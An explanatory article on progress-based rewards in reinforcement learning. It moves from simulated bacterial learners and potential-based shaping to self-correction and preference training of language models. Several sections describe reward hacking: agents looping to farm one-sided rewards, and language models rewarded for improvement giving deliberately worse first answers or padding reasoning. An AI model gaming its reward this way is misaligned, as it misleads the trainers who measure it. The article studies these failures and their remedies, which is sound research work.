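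For each action, the agent keeps a running average Q of the costs c it has met, and updates it by

Q ← Q + α(c − Q)

where α is the learning rate. On about nine steps out of ten, the agent simply keeps going. On the others, it includes the latest costs in its averages and picks the cheaper action, except that with probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks at random.

The agent keeps separate averages for places above and below the background concentration. This is its only information about the concentration level, and it is too coarse for comparing peaks. In one landscape, the background is 5 and the two peaks reach about 6.8 and 5.4, so the agent classes both as high.

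When agents started at random positions in this landscape, those that explored little and learned fast were split about evenly between the two peaks after a million steps. Each had climbed the nearest peak and stayed there. An agent that started near the lower peak reached the higher one soonest at intermediate rates of exploration and learning. If it explored too little, it turned back almost every time it started downhill, and if it explored too much, it hardly followed the gradient.

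Agents can escape the trap given enough time. Those that explore little then gather more strongly at the higher peak than those that explore a lot, so the best exploration rate falls as the simulation gets longer. Trapping was also weaker in preliminary two-dimensional simulations, where a tumble picks a random new direction.

In their 2026 sequel, Pramanik and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing cost with the two-lobed weighting curve of real cells, so the size of a change counted too. They also let the agent secrete attractant, which raised the concentration around it. The more it secreted, the longer it took to move from the lower peak to the higher one. Intermediate rates again gave the fastest search. At those rates, the learner found the higher peak sooner than a simulated cell that used the same curve without learning.

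Neither learner looks ahead. The running average includes only the immediate reward for the action just taken, which is equivalent to a discount factor of 0. To leave the lower peak by the easier route, the agent has to go downhill for about 180 steps, and each step is penalized. The trapping could therefore come from short-sightedness rather than from the missing level. Analyzing the same problem for a learner that adds up future rewards would test this.

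### Adding up the changes

Let Φ(s) be the level in state s, and let the reward for moving from s to s′ be the change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, the levels along the way cancel:

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})) = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

This is a telescoping sum. On the ring, a trip from the lower peak to the higher one first loses 0.7 and then gains 2.1, for a total of 1.4. The trip the other way round goes through a deeper valley, but the total is still 1.4.

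The rewards cancel only if they reflect the size of each change as well as its direction. If the agent gained 1 for each step up and lost 1 for each step down, the same trip would earn about 80 in one direction and 37 in the other, because the total would depend on the lengths of the slopes instead of their heights.

An undiscounted sum depends only on where the agent ends up. An agent that sits in a valley and reaches the peak on its last step earns as much as one that has been there all along. Discounting removes this oddity. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of the changes is

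−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) · (Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

Every level after the first appears in the sum twice. It is added when the agent arrives and subtracted one step later, when the agent moves on. The subtracted term has one more factor of γ, so a fraction 1 − γ of the level remains.

The long bracket is the return of an agent that receives the level as its reward at every step. Because the starting level is the same for every policy and 1 − γ is positive, a far-sighted learner ranks all policies in the same order whether its reward is the level or the change. The weights on the later levels add up to 1, so the discounted sum of changes equals a weighted average of future levels minus the starting level. Adding 100 to every level raises both the average and the starting level by 100 and leaves their difference the same, so the only information lost in an endless run of changes is a constant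 added to every level.

Suppose three places in a row have levels of 2, 1 and 3. An agent starts at the place with level 2 and has a discount factor of 0.9. It can stay there, or cross the dip to the place with level 3 and stay there, or keep shuttling between levels 3 and 1 once it has crossed. The returns depend on what the reward is:

| Reward for each step | Stay at 2 | Cross to 3 and stay | Cross, then shuttle |
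|---|---|---|---|
| Level, Φ(s′) | 20 | 28 | 19.5 |
| Change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | 0.8 | −0.05 |
| Discounted change, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Gains only, max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) | 0 | 1.8 | 9.5 |

The three policies rank in the same order in the first two rows, but the gaps in the second row are a tenth as large. With the change reward, crossing earns −1 and then +2 a step later, so it is worth −1 + 2γ. If γ is below 0.5, this is negative and the agent does better to stay at the lower peak. An agent with such a low γ also does better to stay when it is rewarded for level, so in this example it stays because it discounts too steeply.

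However, a far-sighted learner stores a different value function in each case. With the change reward, the value is 2 at level 1, 0.8 at level 2 and 0 at the top, so it measures the room for improvement. The best places in a poor pond and a rich one both have a value of 0. If the learner could choose where to start, and the choice itself carried no reward or penalty, it would prefer the bottom of a valley near a tall peak. The equivalence assumes a fixed starting point, an assumption that can fail when language models are rewarded for improving on their own first answer.

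The lost constant also matters if the learner can end the run. Suppose the three levels are −3, −4 and −2, and ending the run brings no further reward or penalty. A learner whose reward is the level would end the run immediately, like the CartPole agent that drops its pole when every step of balancing earns a negative reward. Under the change reward, ending the run is equivalent to staying at the last level forever. A learner with that reward would cross to the place with level −2 and then have no reason to leave.

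### Adding a hint without changing the task

Engineers rarely use progress as the only reward. More often they add it to a task in which the real reward comes only at the goal, because a beginner that moves at random may never get there. The danger is that the hint changes the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy unchanged, whatever the task. Their answer, now known as potential-based shaping, is

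F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This reward differs from the plain change only in the γ that multiplies the new level. With that γ, each level between the first and last enters the discounted sum twice, with equal weight and opposite signs, and cancels out. After T steps the total is γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) points out that if the potential is bounded, the first term vanishes over an endless run, leaving only −Φ(s₀).

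All three policies in the table therefore get −2. If potential-based shaping is the only reward, it ranks no policy above another, and an agent that sits in the valley does as well as one that climbs. If it is added to the task's own reward, it can't outweigh that reward, however badly the engineer has chosen Φ. Individual steps can still give a positive reward, such as the 1.7 for moving from level 1 to level 3, but staying at level 3 then gives −0.3 per step. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about cycles, where single steps may give a positive reward but no policy can raise its return by looping.

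Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any addition of another form can make the best policy worse in some task, unless the engineer knows more about how the task works. The plain change is such an addition, because it equals F plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). If γ is 0.99, the extra term is 1% of the level at every step, which may be enough to make an agent linger where the level is high instead of finishing the task.

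Although shaping adds nothing to the comparison between policies, it helps by making useful information available earlier. Klassen's 2016 slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, show that shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s. If Φ equalled the best achievable return from each state, the learner would have only zeros left to estimate. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose value estimates start at Φ.

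The potential thus acts as a first guess about levels, which experience then corrects. The formula also matches the one for the dopamine-like error δ when no reward arrives, with a fixed Φ in place of the learned V. *PGPO* (2026) applies the idea to agents that act over many turns. It estimates each state's potential from groups of attempts that share that state, and uses the change in potential from one turn to the next to assign credit to each turn.

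### Paying for gains without charging for losses

Both versions of the progress reward in the middle rows of the table penalize going down. Without this penalty, an agent that shuttles between levels 3 and 1 gets more than five times as much reward as one that crosses once and stays at the top. It gains reward in the same way as the thermostat that lets the room cool so that it can heat it again.

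In the best-known case, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to a passage that Klassen quotes, the agent in their first experiments was rewarded for heading towards the goal but not penalised for heading away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

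Klassen reduces the problem to a few positions in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. A bonus of 3 for each step towards the goal raises the reward for that step to 2, while a step back still gives −1. A step forward and a step back then total 1, so without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth long enough collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each step back removes this gain, because the two steps then total −2, as they did without the bonus.

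*E. coli* also responds more readily to gains than to losses, but nothing in the cell reinforces the behavior that raised the signal, so it doesn't learn to exploit this asymmetry by swimming in circles.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested the one-sided reward directly in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*. Their agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid within 324 steps, passing through the single opening in a wall or a line of lava. The reward for reaching the goal was at most 1. The one-sided bonus rewarded every reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal. After 3 million training steps, none of the 20 runs with this bonus had learned the task, and the trained agents looped in nearly every episode.

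Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares, including the turns, is worth up to about 2.0 with their discount factor of 0.99. Over 324 steps, it would earn a bonus of roughly 6.4. The trained agents collected 11 or more, so they must have found loops that earned more, probably longer ones that waste fewer steps on turning. Agents usually learned to reach the goal when they were given the two-sided, potential-based version of the same distance signal.

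Loops also arise unintentionally. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play the opening hours of a video game in which the player's creatures fight and lose health. To teach the agents to use healing centres, they rewarded every gain in health and did not penalize losses. When the agent started with the creature Bulbasaur, it learned to fight wild Zubats in a cave. Each creature has a move that restores its own health by draining the other's, so the fights went on almost endlessly and the agent kept earning reward.

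| Bulbasaur runs | With healing reward | Without healing reward |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of heals | 399 | 9 |
| Reached the city beyond the cave | 0% | 26% |

The agent could see its creatures' health throughout, but the reward gave it no reason to keep that health high instead of repeatedly losing and regaining it. Removing the reward could also hurt performance. With Squirtle, a creature for which the agent rarely exploited the reward, removing it cut the share of playthroughs that beat the second gym leader from 27% to 7%, although results varied widely between runs. Pleines and colleagues did not report a version that penalized lost health. Such a penalty would have removed the incentive for the Zubat fights, but it might also have discouraged the fights that the game requires.

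*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes agents that controlled small armies in the game StarCraft II. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemies' health and shields. Some enemies' shields recover over time, and the agents learned to let them recover and then damage them again instead of finishing the enemy off. Here too, the agents gained reward whenever the shields fell and lost none when they recovered.

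### The same best policy, but different learning

Ng and colleagues' proof is about which policy is best, but a learner may never find that policy. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that learning speed depends on how the engineer defines the potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials on their grids, one based on straight-line distance to the goal and one on walking distance around obstacles. Their agent had no memory and saw only a small area around itself, so the potential gave it information about the map beyond its view.

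On the lava grid, agents with a view of seven by seven squares had an average success rate over training of 84% when shaping used walking distance and 56% without shaping. With straight-line distance the rate was 45%, which is not clearly different from the rate without shaping. Agents without shaping failed mostly because they couldn't find the opening. Shaping with walking distance leads agents through it, whereas straight-line distance can lead them towards the lava.

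Straight-line shaping also led to more deaths early in training. During the first 500,000 steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava, compared with 23% without shaping. The cause was a rule of potential-based shaping that every final state must have a potential of 0. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so the rule gave lava the same potential as the goal. Halfway along, a step into lava gave a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best possible step towards the goal gave only about 0.12. The total shaping reward over an episode is the same whether the agent dies or succeeds, and the goal's own reward makes success better. But an agent that has never reached the goal has only the shaping reward to learn from.

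A different failure appeared on the grid with a wall when the agent could see only five by five squares. With walking-distance shaping, 3 of 10 runs never learned and went in loops, although every run without shaping learned. One possible cause was the factor γ, which gave the agent a small positive reward for standing still because the potentials were negative. This reward was larger farther from the goal. In the failed runs, the agent earned a total undiscounted reward of about 2.5 to 2.8 when an episode ran out of time, more than the roughly 2.1 for reaching the goal.

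To test this explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every state except the final ones. Standing still now brought a small penalty, and the ranking of policies hardly changed. Even so, 2 of 10 runs never learned, so the reward for standing still can't be the whole explanation, and the cause remains unknown. The added constant also introduced a shaping penalty of nearly 1 on the last step into the goal, and half the runs were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of training episodes after 500,000 steps.

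A constant that makes no difference to a learner with perfect estimates can matter a good deal to one that is still learning. The training method uses stretches much shorter than a whole episode, and the changes don't fully cancel over them.

### Rewards for learning progress

An agent can also make progress in what it knows. Curiosity researchers look for rewards that make an agent explore when the task itself seldom provides any. One option is to reward novelty. Dharna and colleagues describe another agent that played Pokémon Red. Peter Whidden built it to receive a reward whenever the screen differed enough from every screen it had stored. The agent soon left its starting room, but then stayed in front of animated water, flowers and wandering characters, because watching them was an easier way to get new screens than travelling to the next town. Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem.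 Whidden solved it in this case by requiring a larger difference before a screen counted as new.

Another option is to reward learning progress, the fall in the agent's prediction error from one measurement to the next. This is the change reward with the negative of the error as the level. Suppose one agent watches coin flips and another tries out a light switch. At first, both predict wrongly half the time. The coin watcher's error stays at 0.5 however long it watches, so a reward for error would give it 0.5 per flip forever, while a reward for progress gives it nothing on average. The agent at the switch soon stops making errors, so it receives a total of 0.5 for its progress and no further reward for staying.

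Leaving the level of error out of the reward helps here, because the agent should ignore a high error that never falls. But the agent then gets no reward for either a subject it has mastered or one it can't learn, so the reward doesn't distinguish between them. It also gets no reward for a subject in which it makes no progress at first, even when more practice would eventually help, so that subject looks unlearnable.

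Rewarding progress protects against noise only if the agent also loses reward when its error rises. Over a short series of coin flips, the measured error might be 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.6 again. If the reward includes both the fall and the rise, they cancel. If it includes only falls, the agent gains 0.2 each time the error drops and can keep collecting reward from the coin indefinitely.

Forgetting raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent's error on a skill falls from 0.5 to 0.1, rises to 0.5 through lack of practice and falls to 0.1 again. If every change counts, the rewards are 0.4, −0.4 and 0.4, so the agent gains nothing by forgetting, and with discounting it loses a little. But if each practice session starts a new comparison, the rise between sessions is not counted, and relearning earns as much reward as learning did the first time. Neural networks often lose old skills while they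 train on new ones. Pleines and colleagues let the length of their Pokémon episodes vary partly to reduce the risk of such forgetting.

An agent rewarded for progress could earn more reward by rotating through skills that it keeps forgetting and relearning. Dharna and colleagues' collection of exploited reward functions has no example of this. The closest case is the StarCraft agents that waited for shields to recover. A direct test would give a curious agent two skills to learn and a network too small to hold both. If the agent switches between the skills more often when progress is measured afresh in each session than when it is measured against the last session's error, then forgetting is increasing its reward.

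## Language models rewarded for improving on their own first answer

An agent that forgets a skill lowers the level from which it can improve. Similarly, a language model rewarded in training for making its second answer better than its first can lower its starting point within a single exchange by giving a worse first answer.

In two-turn self-correction training, the model answers a problem, receives an instruction to look for mistakes, and answers again. A program checks both answers and scores them r1 and r2, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the basic version, the model never receives the scores, so it must determine without them whether its first answer needs changing.

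Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues showed why trainers might want to reward the gain, r2 − r1, in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Before training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of maths problems at the first attempt but only 41.4% at the second, because it changed more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected. Training that rewarded only the second answer improved both attempts without widening the gap between them. The model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which gets as much reward on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes. Adding a bonus for the gain is meant to make learning to correct mistakes more rewarding.

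### When a worse first answer pays

Ordinary progress rewards add up to the final level minus the starting level, and the learner usually can't choose where it starts. Here the starting level is r1, which depends on the model's own first answer. If λ is the weight on the gain, the total reward is

r1 + λ(r2 − r1) = (1 − λ)·r1 + λ·r2

When λ is below 1, a better first answer raises the total reward. When λ is 1, the first answer's score doesn't count. When λ is above 1, that score has a negative weight, so a worse first answer raises the total as long as it doesn't lower the second answer's score too much. If the reward is only the difference between the two scores, the first answer's weight is −1.

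Suppose one model answers as well as it can both times, averaging 0.6 on the first answer and 0.7 on the second. Another always gives a useless first answer that scores 0, then averages 0.6 on the second because it has no good draft to build on.

| Reward | Weight of r1 | Model that tries both times | Model with useless first answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| λ = 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
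| λ = 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Difference alone | −1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In this example, giving a useless first answer increases the total reward once λ exceeds 1.2. The threshold is above 1 because it also lowers the second answer's score by 0.1.

Progress can also be counted from a blank page, so that the first answer is a gain of r1 and the revision is a further gain of r2 − r1. If both gains count equally, they add up to r2, and the model gets nothing from making its first answer worse. If the second gain counts for more, a worse first answer raises the total reward for the same final answer. The model doesn't need to plan this, since training reinforces whatever raised the reward.

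### SCoRe: a large bonus that the first answer never receives

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first stage trains the model only on its second answer, with a penalty that keeps its first answers close to the original model's. In the second stage, the first answer receives a reward of r1 and the second receives r2 + 10(r2 − r1). The second answer therefore receives 11 if it corrects a wrong first answer, 1 if it keeps a right one, and −10 if it replaces a right one with a wrong one.

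The two turns together earn 11·r2 − 9·r1, which is equivalent to a λ of 5.5. SCoRe credits each answer only with its own reward, so a worse first answer earns no extra reward. If training credited the total to both answers, it would strongly favour wrong first answers. By the time the model writes its second answer, r1 is fixed, so subtracting 10·r1 works like a baseline. On average, the bonus makes the second answer count eleven times as much. Training on one answer can still affect the other because both come from the same network, but no part of the reward favours a low r1.

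Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first answer with 0.8 times the second answer's reward, and the model went back to leaving its answers unchanged. That run used a bonus multiplier of 1 instead of 10, which kept the first answer's weight positive (1 − 0.8 = 0.2), so it didn't test the exploit. With a multiplier of 10, the weight would have been 1 − 8 = −7.

After training with SCoRe, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 60.0% of 500 maths problems at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. Without the bonus for improving on its first answer, it solved 60.0% and 62.6%, so the bonus added about nine correct answers at the second attempt and did not change first-attempt accuracy. On a programming test, a different Gemini model's first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, a difference of about two problems.

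### CoCoS: a smaller penalty on the first answer

In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) warn explicitly that a model rewarded only for improvement (r2 − r1) may deliberately make its first answer worse. SCoRe's first stage failed on the models they used, which had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Of one model's wrong second answers, 93% were barely changed from the first, compared with 32% for a Gemini model. They think that a penalty that kept the first answer from shifting during training therefore kept the second from shifting too. In support of this, training didn't collapse when they taught the model beforehand to change its answers.

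Their own method, CoCoS, drops that penalty and gives both answers the reward (r2 − r1) + w·r1, where r1 and r2 are the fractions of tests that the first and second answers pass. Partial improvements therefore count. They compared four values of w.

| w | Total reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | r2 − r1 | The model often widened the gap by lowering r1 |
| 0.5 | r2 − 0.5·r1 | The model learned to correct itself |
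| 1 | r2 | The two answers became closely tied, with no self-correction |
| 2 | r2 + r1 | Training was unstable |

With w at 0.5, the model Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 45.0% of a set of basic Python problems at the first attempt and 54.2% at the second. The second attempt corrected a wrong answer on 11.0% of the problems and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 1.8%. The original model, given three worked examples, had solved 43.8% at the first attempt and 44.6% at the second. First answers didn't get worse, but nearly all of the improvement over the original model was in the second answers.

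The chosen reward weakens the incentive to give a bad first answer but doesn't remove it. The first answer still has a weight of −0.5, equivalent to a λ of 2. If r1 falls by 0.2 and r2 stays the same, the total rises by 0.1. Lowering r1 reduces the total only if it lowers r2 by more than half as much. Such a drop in r2 is likely for small models that mostly copy their first answer, which may be why CoCoS works for them. A larger model that can write a good second answer from scratch might still get a higher total by giving a bad first one.

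### The exploit in practice

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained models to keep correct answers when challenged and give up wrong ones. The model answers a question, argues against its answer in a separate context, judges whether the opposing answer is correct, and then gives a final answer. Training doesn't reward the arguing turn, so the model gets no reward for arguing weakly.

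The model earns 1 point for a correct first answer, 1 point for a correct final answer and 0.4 for a correct judgement. It loses 0.5 for abandoning a correct answer or rejecting a valid correction. If both the first answer and the opposing answer are wrong, a correct final answer earns 2 points, because the model has to find it unaided.

A model that is right throughout earns 2.4 points. One that starts wrong, faces a wrong opposing answer and then finds the right one also earns 2.4, because the doubled credit replaces the lost first point. If it fails to find the right answer, it earns at most 0.4. Under this reward, a deliberate mistake can match the score for being right throughout but never beat it.

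Abbasloo and Cheng report that the exploit is real and that they have observed it in their own code, though they give no rate. They ran three checks on the trained models:

- **First answers:** Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 53.3% to 55.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 36.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Abbasloo and Cheng treat this as a control, not a result, because every kind of training they compared raised it.
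- **Copying:** When training rewarded the judgement, the final answer matched the opposing one in 39% to 42% of cases. When training rewarded only the first answer, the figure was 69%, and when the model didn't have to give a judgement it was 71%.
- **Format:** Fewer than 2% of the first and final answers were malformed, so the model wasn't gaining reward that way.

They caution that a model that rejects valid corrections would pass all three checks. Their trained Qwen3-8B did reject more of them, ending on the right answer 53.3% of the time when the challenger was right and the model wrong, down from 84.1%. But when the model was right and the challenger wrong, it kept its answer 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%. The second situation was about three times as common, so accuracy after a challenge rose from 63.5% to 75.8%.

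Average first-answer accuracy could also hide deliberate mistakes. If training fixes ten first answers and ruins three, the average still goes up. A stricter check would track the questions the model used to answer correctly and compare the results with a run that gives no extra reward for unaided corrections. The data should already exist, because computing a gain requires r1.

### What it costs to protect the first answer

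SCoRe credits the first answer only with its own score, which removes the direct incentive to degrade it. But a first answer then gets no credit for being easy to correct, so a draft with one obvious slip scores 0, the same as a hopeless one. *MusaCoder* (2026), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, also prioritizes the first answer, because users will mostly rely on it. It trains on single answers, then adds revisions with a reward anchored to the first answer.

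A second remedy is to hold the first answer fixed. In *MM-ReCoder*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write code that reproduces a chart, look at the chart its code draws, and revise the code. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, the model writes one first answer and eight revisions of it, and is trained only on the revisions. All eight share the same r1, so it cancels out when training compares their rewards.

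Training only the second answer improves first answers only as a side effect, which isn't guaranteed. Tang and colleagues did see some improvement. When Cho and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B this way, its first answers solved 36.4% of the Python problems, compared with 48.2% under CoCoS. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, training only the second answer produced slightly better first answers than CoCoS did.

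Holding first answers close to the original model's can have a similar drawback. Abbasloo and Cheng's own runs of SCoRe on Gemma-2 9B spent half of training in the stage that does this. The trained model's first answers to a set of school maths questions were right 66.7% of the time, compared with 82% to 85% for other kinds of training. About 5% of SCoRe's first answers in training were malformed, which may explain part of the gap.

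The third remedy rewards only the final answer. Tang and colleagues found that this worked best in their second stage, after the model had learned to revise. But the reward is the same whether the right answer comes first or second. Kumar and colleagues found that this remedy led models to stop correcting themselves, and Cho and colleagues found the same.

If the model receives helpful feedback between attempts, it can also learn to leave the work for later attempts. In *Progress-SQL*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write database queries in up to four attempts. After each failure, the model received hints derived from the correct query. A correct query earned 2 points, halved for every extra attempt, and the model also earned up to 1 point for how much more similar its last attempt was to the correct query than its first was.

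Without the halving, success on the second attempt earns 2 points plus the gain, which is more than success on the first. Zhang and colleagues trained a model this way and tested it without hints, on a single attempt. It answered 47.5% of one set of database questions correctly, compared with 64.3% for the version with halving and 52.3% before training. They attribute the drop to reliance on the hints and not to deliberate mistakes. The reward favoured both, so the result doesn't show which one caused the drop. A run that rewarded late successes in full but left out the bonus for the gain could show whether reliance on hints is enough to cause it.

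*LEAP* (2026) sets the reward for a second-turn correction according to how often the model's sampled attempts succeed on the first turn. A correction earns nearly the full reward when few first attempts succeed, and less as more of them do, but a model whose first answers all failed would still earn most of the full reward by correcting them.

### Progress between reasoning steps

Trainers can also reward progress between the steps of a single answer. The reward for each step is the change in the estimated chance that the solution will end up right. As with other progress rewards, the model gains nothing by making a mistake and then correcting it, as long as falls count as well as rises. It also can't gain by lowering its starting chance, which depends on the problem and the model's general ability rather than on a first answer that it could deliberately make worse.

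Adding up the steps' scores instead of the changes rewards padding. If each step scores 0.9, a five-step answer earns 4.5 points, and adding five sound but unnecessary steps raises that to 9. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), researchers have identified this summing as a primary cause of reward hacking with models that score steps. Using the minimum of the future rewards instead substantially reduced the problem. Padding can't raise the minimum, but the model also gets no extra reward for improving any step except the weakest.

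Another remedy is to reward good intermediate behaviour only if the final answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this after a training run in which the total reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model could earn the behaviour rewards without answering correctly. But this wouldn't remove the incentive to get the first answer wrong, because a bonus of r2 − r1 that applies only when r2 is 1 still gives 1 point after a wrong first answer and none after a right one.

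These calculations also assume that the scores are accurate. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a case in which one model repeatedly revised its output and another judged it. The judge's scores could keep rising while the true quality fell, even without further training. Rewarding the level instead of the gain would not fix this, because both depend on the same faulty judge.

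## Reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

For many requests, such as a condolence letter or advice about a quarrel, no program can check the answer, and people find it hard to give consistent scores. Trainers therefore show raters two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model on many such choices. The reward model can then give any single answer a score that looks like a level, although the data behind it contain only comparisons.

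### One free constant for every prompt

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

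Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so a reward model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding any amount b(x) to all the scores for prompt x leaves every predicted preference unchanged, which makes the zero level "arbitrary for each prompt". Suppose two answers to a tax question score 2 and 1, and two answers to a medical question score −5 and −6. In both cases, the model predicts a 73% preference for the higher-scoring answer. Adding 7 to both medical scores makes them 2 and 1 and fits the data equally well. The same comparisons could come from two excellent medical answers or two dangerous ones.

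A trained reward model still outputs a score for each answer. Suppose part of the network detects whether a prompt is about medicine and adds a fixed amount to the score if it is. That amount is the same for both answers in a pair, so changing it doesn't improve or worsen the fit to the comparisons. Its size depends on the network's random starting values and the rest of training.

### Training that doesn't need the constant

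When trainers use these scores to improve a chatbot, they usually penalize it for moving far from its starting version, the reference model. Zhao derives the policy that strikes the best balance:

π(A|x) is proportional to π_ref(A|x) · e^(r(x, A)/τ)

Here π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained chatbot and the reference model give to answer A, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding b(x) to the scores multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and τ is 1, scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of −5 and −6. The formula has the same form as the power law for where bacteria gather, with the score in place of the logarithm of the concentration and 1/τ in place of the exponent β.

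Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method from 2023, takes advantage of the missing constant to do without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the score gives

r(x, A) = τ · ln(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) + a term that depends only on x

The last term involves a sum over every possible answer, which is too long to compute. But the term is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. Trainers can therefore fit the chatbot's own probabilities directly to the raters' choices.

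DPO also leaves the overall level of the two answers' probabilities undetermined, because it compares only how much each has changed from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives each answer a probability of 10%. Moving them to 20% and 10% fits a preference for the first exactly as well as moving them to 2% and 1%. In the second case, 97% of the probability belongs to other answers, which the raters never compared. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how both probabilities often fall when the two answers are of similar quality.

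Training the chatbot to imitate the better answer raises that answer's probability directly. Pang and colleagues used DPO on pairs with a clear gap in quality, then imitation on the better answers from nearly tied pairs. LLaMA-3-8B trained this way had a length-adjusted win rate of 14.4% against GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 9.4% with ordinary DPO. However, two methods that added a term to DPO to keep the better answer's probability from falling reached less than 5%, so preventing the fall doesn't by itself explain the gain.

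### Finding the best option without knowing how good it is

Comparisons alone can be enough to find an optimum. If a dial has one best setting and results get steadily worse on either side of it, comparing the settings one third and two thirds of the way along rules out a third of the dial. If the higher setting gives the better result, the best one can't be in the lowest third, and if the lower setting does, it can't be in the highest third. Repeating this on the remaining range narrows the search to 0.03% of the dial after 20 comparisons. The search works equally well whether the best result scores 5 or 105.

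The search requires a single peak, a judge who never errs and the ability to compare any two settings. If there are two peaks, the search may settle on the lower one. But a judge who can compare any two settings can compare the peaks directly, whereas a bacterium has to swim from one to the other.

Trainers of language models often have to use whatever pairs of answers they can get, and these answers may be worse than what the model already writes. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proves that such pairs can still help a much simpler learner that sorts points into two classes. This learner's accuracy depends only on the angle between its direction in a high-dimensional space and the correct direction.

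Suppose a student classifies 80% of points correctly, and two teachers classify 67% and 60% correctly. For each point, the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the worse teacher's. On average, this moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse teacher's. The better teacher's direction is closer to the correct one, so the difference has a component in the correct direction, however poor both teachers are.

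Let a₀, a₁ and a₂ be the cosines of the angles that the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher make with the correct direction. In this example they are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The student improves if

(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ · overlap

where the overlap measures how far the difference between the teachers points in the same wrong direction as the student. The left side is 0.072, so the overlap has to be below 0.09. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated errors are almost perpendicular and the overlap is close to zero.

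The proof also requires training to stop in time, because the push includes the teachers' errors. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, endless training would leave the student in this example correct only about 55% of the time, and stopping at the best moment would gain only about 0.1 percentage points. If both teachers err in the same direction, most of the error cancels when one is subtracted from the other, and endless training would bring the student to about 87%. This may help explain why the method works better in language models, where Geng and colleagues took both teachers from the same family, but the proof covers only the simple learner.

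### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

For their main experiment, Geng and colleagues used DPO to train Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model with 8 billion parameters. A small model wrote all the preferred answers and an even smaller one wrote all the rejected ones. No judge checked which answer was better. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks, with each small model's own score in brackets.

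| Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B (55.5) | Llama 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B (57.5) | Qwen 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data, mostly from much stronger models | | 63.0 |

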